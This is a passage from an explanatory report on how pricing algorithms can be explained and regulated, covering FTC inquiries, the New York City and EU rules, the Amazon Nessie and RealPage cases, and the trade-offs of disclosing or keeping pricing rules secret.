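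The FTC's examples of practices that would raise concerns without such a disclosure include a hotel charging more because its data suggest a guest is travelling to a funeral, and a ride-hailing company charging more because a passenger has no rival's app on her phone. The disclosure would be very useful to the passenger, because she could install another app and see whether the price fell. The FTC also wants customers to be able to correct false information. A guest whose data wrongly suggest a funeral can object only if she knows what the hotel inferred.

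Under the proposal, a guest still wouldn't learn how much the data changed her price. The proposal also isn't binding, so the FTC would have to prove in each case that the seller broke an existing law. The agency received more than 3,700 comments, according to National Law Review's *FTC to Launch New Study on Personalized Pricing*, and had not issued a final version by early November.

A New York City bill would give customers the right to ask a business what personal data it considered in setting a particular price, and how it considered them. The bill, which the city council passed 44 to 5 on 12 November 2026, would also ban most pricing based on personal data (Smalley, *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, 2026). It would still permit some discounts, such as those based only on a customer's past purchases from the same business (Frankfurt Kurnit Klein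 & Selz, *New York City Passes Personalized Pricing Law*, 2026). The mayor has indicated that he will sign the bill, which would take effect a year later. Seattle passed a similar ban in October, and a similar state bill in New York was still waiting for the governor's signature on 24 November.

This right would change what firms have to record. If a guest asks in August about a price from June, the hotel needs the inputs its software received in June and a way to find out how the software used them. City authorities could also demand the data.

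Regulators still need causal evidence to enforce a ban. Since October 2026, Maryland has prohibited large food shops and food-delivery services from using personal data to raise the price of most groceries for a specific consumer. To prove a violation, the state has to show that the data raised the price. The legislature dropped wording that would have extended part of the ban to groups of consumers, so a shop that uses personal data to sort customers into price groups might argue that it never set a price for a specific consumer.

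### People and workers in the European Union

European data-protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The right covers decisions that software makes on its own and that have legal or similarly serious effects. Refusing someone credit usually qualifies, but charging 160 for a hotel room probably doesn't.

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this right requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment found her credit too weak. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The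 court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

This is a counterfactual explanation of the software's workings, close to what Vaassen recommends. A firm can check it by changing one input and rerunning a frozen copy of the software. But such an explanation doesn't show whether the decision was sensible. A customer might learn that she would have got the contract with one more year at the same address, although moving house has no effect on whether people pay their phone bills.

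Ride-hailing drivers had already won a broader reading of the right in April 2023, when the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in cases against Uber and Ola, an Indian competitor. The court treated the assignment of rides and the calculation of prices as automated decisions that significantly affected drivers, so the companies had to explain the main criteria and their role in those decisions. The companies could not refuse by making a general appeal to trade secrets.

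The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, requires platforms to disclose how their automated systems work instead of leaving disclosure to individual lawsuits. Platforms must tell workers which kinds of decisions these systems make or support, which main parameters they use, and the relative importance of those parameters. They must also give this information to workers' representatives, and to authorities on request. Workers can also ask for an explanation of an individual decision.

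A list of parameters with their importance has the weaknesses of feature attribution. Anna, the driver in the earlier matching example, could not learn from it why she lost the airport trip. The platform could instead explain the individual decision by telling her that she would have got the trip if another driver had been busy. It could do this without naming Ben or publishing his scores.

Drivers could not use either the right to information or the list to find out how a new pay system affected their income. They need pooled records for that, like those of the British Uber drivers.

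### Regulators

The most detailed demands come from the FTC. *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation Inquiry* (FTC, 2026), released on 28 October 2026, announced orders to nine companies. *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay* (Smalley, 2026) lists them as JetBlue, Delta, United, Lyft, Uber, DoorDash, Instacart, Walmart and Target. The companies have 45 days to respond, so most answers are due in mid-December.

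The FTC's orders are part of a study and don't accuse anyone of breaking the law, but the companies have to comply. According to The Legal 500's *FTC's Section 6(b) Orders On Personalized Pricing And Pay* (2026), for every method that uses personal information to set prices, a company must list the inputs and tools, describe each step, explain how it deals with missing data, and state when it changes or overrides the result. It must also provide every analysis and A/B test that evaluated these practices, and explain how each method affects prices, pay, the supply of workers and customers' access to the product.

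The pricing tests are the most valuable part of the disclosure. A description of the software can show that a passenger's past purchases raised her fare from 20 to 23, but not how many passengers stopped booking at 23. Companies that have randomised their prices may know this, and the FTC can now read their results. It should also ask how the companies ran the tests, since interference could have distorted the results.

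A company that has run no experiments may base its account of these effects on ordinary sales records, which are weaker evidence. A company official must swear to the report, which discourages lying but doesn't remove confounding in those records.

The orders also cover how platforms distribute work. National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study* explains that the orders define "offer assignment" as which jobs a platform offers to which workers, in what order, and which jobs it hides from them. Workers can't ask about jobs they don't know exist, so the company has to provide this information.

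The FTC chose these recipients to fill a gap left by an earlier study. In 2024 it sent orders to eight firms that sold pricing tools or advice, including the consultancies McKinsey and Accenture, but according to the agency's release, it "learned nothing about actual pricing decisions" from them. This is plausible, because a supplier knows what its software can do but may not know which features a client switched on or how often the client's staff overrode it. Conversely, an airline that rents its pricing software may be unable to explain the model inside it, so the new orders require companies to name the vendors that supply their tools.

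Even complete answers would leave much of the market outcome unexplained. The orders concern personal data, and software can set a high price without it. If the two hotels both charged every guest 160, neither would have any personalised prices to report. The orders also call for descriptions and documents rather than a working copy of the software, so the FTC can't test how the software would respond to new situations.

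Customers may learn little directly from the study, because the FTC publishes confidential answers only in combined or anonymous form. It can share the answers with other enforcement agencies under certain conditions.

### Courts

Lawsuits can bring out documents about what a firm wanted its software to achieve. The best-known example concerns Project Nessie, a pricing system Amazon used in the 2010s. In 2023 the FTC and 17 states sued Amazon, and a less redacted version of their complaint described the system. The FTC alleges that Nessie predicted which products other online shops would raise prices on if Amazon did, raised Amazon's prices for those products, and kept them high once the others had followed. It alleges that this brought Amazon more than $1 billion in extra profit. Amazon responds that the FTC has mischaracterised the system. It says Nessie was meant to stop price matching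 from driving prices to unsustainably low levels, that it didn't work as intended, and that the company scrapped it years ago.

Someone collecting prices would have seen Amazon raise a price and other shops do the same, which could also happen if a manufacturer raised its wholesale price. Internal documents can help separate these explanations because they show what the system was designed to predict, but they are weaker evidence of its effect. The FTC alleges that Amazon switched Nessie off during Prime Day sales and the holiday season, when it expected more outside attention, and then switched it on again. Comparing prices when Nessie was on and off would probably exaggerate its effect, because Amazon didn't choose the periods at random, as it would in a switchback experiment, and shops cut many prices during big sales anyway.

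The FTC challenges Amazon's Nessie system as an unfair method of competition. That charge can apply to one firm acting alone, so the FTC did not have to claim that Amazon had agreed on prices with anyone. It is unclear whether the courts will accept the charge against a system that only predicts how rivals will react.

#### Responsibility without a full explanation

Courts can often hold a firm responsible without knowing how its software set a price. The Court of Justice did so in *Eturas*, a 2016 case about a Lithuanian booking system that many travel agencies used. The system's administrator sent the agencies a message that it would cap online discounts at 3 percent, then changed the software to apply the cap. Agencies could still give larger discounts, but only by taking extra technical steps.

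The court ruled that an agency that knew about the message could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice, which is coordination short of a formal agreement. The agency could rebut this presumption by showing that it had publicly distanced itself from the cap, reported it to the authorities, or systematically given larger discounts. To prove that an agency had read the message, the authority needed more evidence than the fact that it was sent.

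Applying this rule does not require calculating how much customers would have paid without the cap. In European law, a concerted practice involves a causal link between the coordination and what firms then do in the market. But if firms know of the coordination and stay in business, courts presume that link unless the firms disprove it. This seems fair, since an agency knows better than the authority why it gave a discount of 3 percent and not 5.

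Lawmakers can also prohibit pricing software from using certain data. Since January 2026, Connecticut has banned landlords from setting rents with software that uses competitors' non-public data to recommend what to charge. A landlord breaks this law by using the software, whether or not rents go up. The settlement that the US Department of Justice and RealPage proposed in November 2025 takes a similar approach. RealPage may not use competitors' non-public data when its software recommends a rent, and may train its models on such data only if they are at least 12 months old. RealPage must also remove or redesign features that discouraged rent cuts, and a court-appointed monitor checks that it complies.

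The monitor can check which data enter the software, which is far easier than proving why a rent is $2,000. The settlement should end any coordination that depends on fresh private data. It won't necessarily bring rents down to the competitive level, because landlords' software can still track public rents, and a demand model that ignores rivals can keep prices high without any private data. A fall in rents after the settlement wouldn't prove that it worked, since new buildings could also lower rents.

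#### Where the cause still matters

Assigning responsibility is much harder when two hotels buy separate software and both programs learn to charge 160. There is no message like the one in *Eturas* and no data sharing to prohibit. An authority that suspects a secret agreement has to infer it from behaviour and rule out other causes of high prices. If the programs learned to punish price cuts by themselves, a complete causal explanation could clear the owners under American law.

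California has made such cases easier to start. Since AB 325 took effect in January 2026, a plaintiff who alleges a price-fixing agreement under the state's competition law no longer has to include facts in the complaint that tend to rule out independent action. The law also bars firms from using a "common pricing algorithm" as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and from coercing another firm to adopt the algorithm's recommended price. It defines such an algorithm as any method that two or more firms use and that relies on competitors' data to influence prices. National Law Review notes that the law doesn't define coercion, so courts will have to.

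This lets more plaintiffs see the evidence. A tenant who suspects that landlords are coordinating usually can't rule out other explanations until she has seen their documents, and under stricter rules a judge might dismiss her case before she could request them. She still has to prove the agreement. The law also does little about the two hotels with separate software, because they have no shared method or agreement.

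Even when a court can hold landlords responsible without a causal estimate, it needs one to award a tenant damages, because it has to decide what her rent would have been without the coordination. Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate of $25 a month is only an average, and the landlords' experts are likely to dispute every assumption behind it.

### How much should stay secret?

Firms give three main reasons for not disclosing more, and they are not equally convincing for every recipient.

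If firms disclose their pricing rules, customers could game them. Suppose the hotel charges 160 but offers 130 to guests who leave its website without booking. If 10 of 50 guests leave, it earns 7,700. Once everyone knows the rule, all 50 leave and it earns 6,500. The hotel earns less, but its guests have only avoided a higher price, which the FTC thinks informed customers should be able to do. Gaming is a much stronger reason to keep fraud checks secret, because thieves who know the criteria can imitate honest customers. It is a weak reason to withhold inputs that customers can't fake, such as the number of rooms left.

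Disclosure could also give away trade secrets. If the hotel uses the simple rule from the earlier example, with a base price, a weight on the rival's price and a surcharge for events, three well-chosen counterfactuals would reveal the whole rule. Each answer reveals less when the software is more complicated. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* offers a sensible way to handle disputes. A firm that claims a trade secret must show the information to a court or data-protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. A national law can't exclude trade secrets from the right altogether.

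The most serious objection to publishing pricing rules is that rivals would learn each other's rules. Suppose two hotels both charge 160, and one announces that its software instantly matches any price cut. If the other cuts its price to 128, both now charge 128, and the hotel that made the first cut earns about 7,373 instead of 7,680. Without the announcement, it might have expected to earn 8,192 and tried the cut. Publishing the rule thus discourages price cuts, and guests keep paying the higher price.

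But secrecy often protects firms from their customers more than from their rivals. A rival can watch a hotel's prices every minute, cut its own price as a test and record the response, while a guest sees one price on one evening. If she doesn't know the rule, she will find it harder to compare offers or notice that her data raised her price, so secrecy can be profitable even when the rule contains nothing worth copying. A firm's claim that secrecy protects competition therefore deserves more scepticism when the rule concerns customers' personal data than when it concerns reactions to competitors.

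Giving different recipients different information removes much of the conflict. A hotel guest needs to know which of her own data changed the price and by how much, and a rival can learn little from that about how the hotel would respond to a price cut. A regulator can examine the response rules and experiments in confidence, but should not then publish individual firms' rules, at least in markets with few sellers.

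Secrecy can also discourage a firm from finding out what its own software does. The FTC's orders require a company to identify the questions it can't answer and who holds the missing information, but the company can't hand over results from a test it never ran. A hotel that has never measured how its prices affect guests has less to disclose than one that has, so rules that cover only existing records may give firms a reason not to measure. New York City's bill would partly correct this by requiring businesses to have procedures for answering customers, but it would not require them to run experiments.
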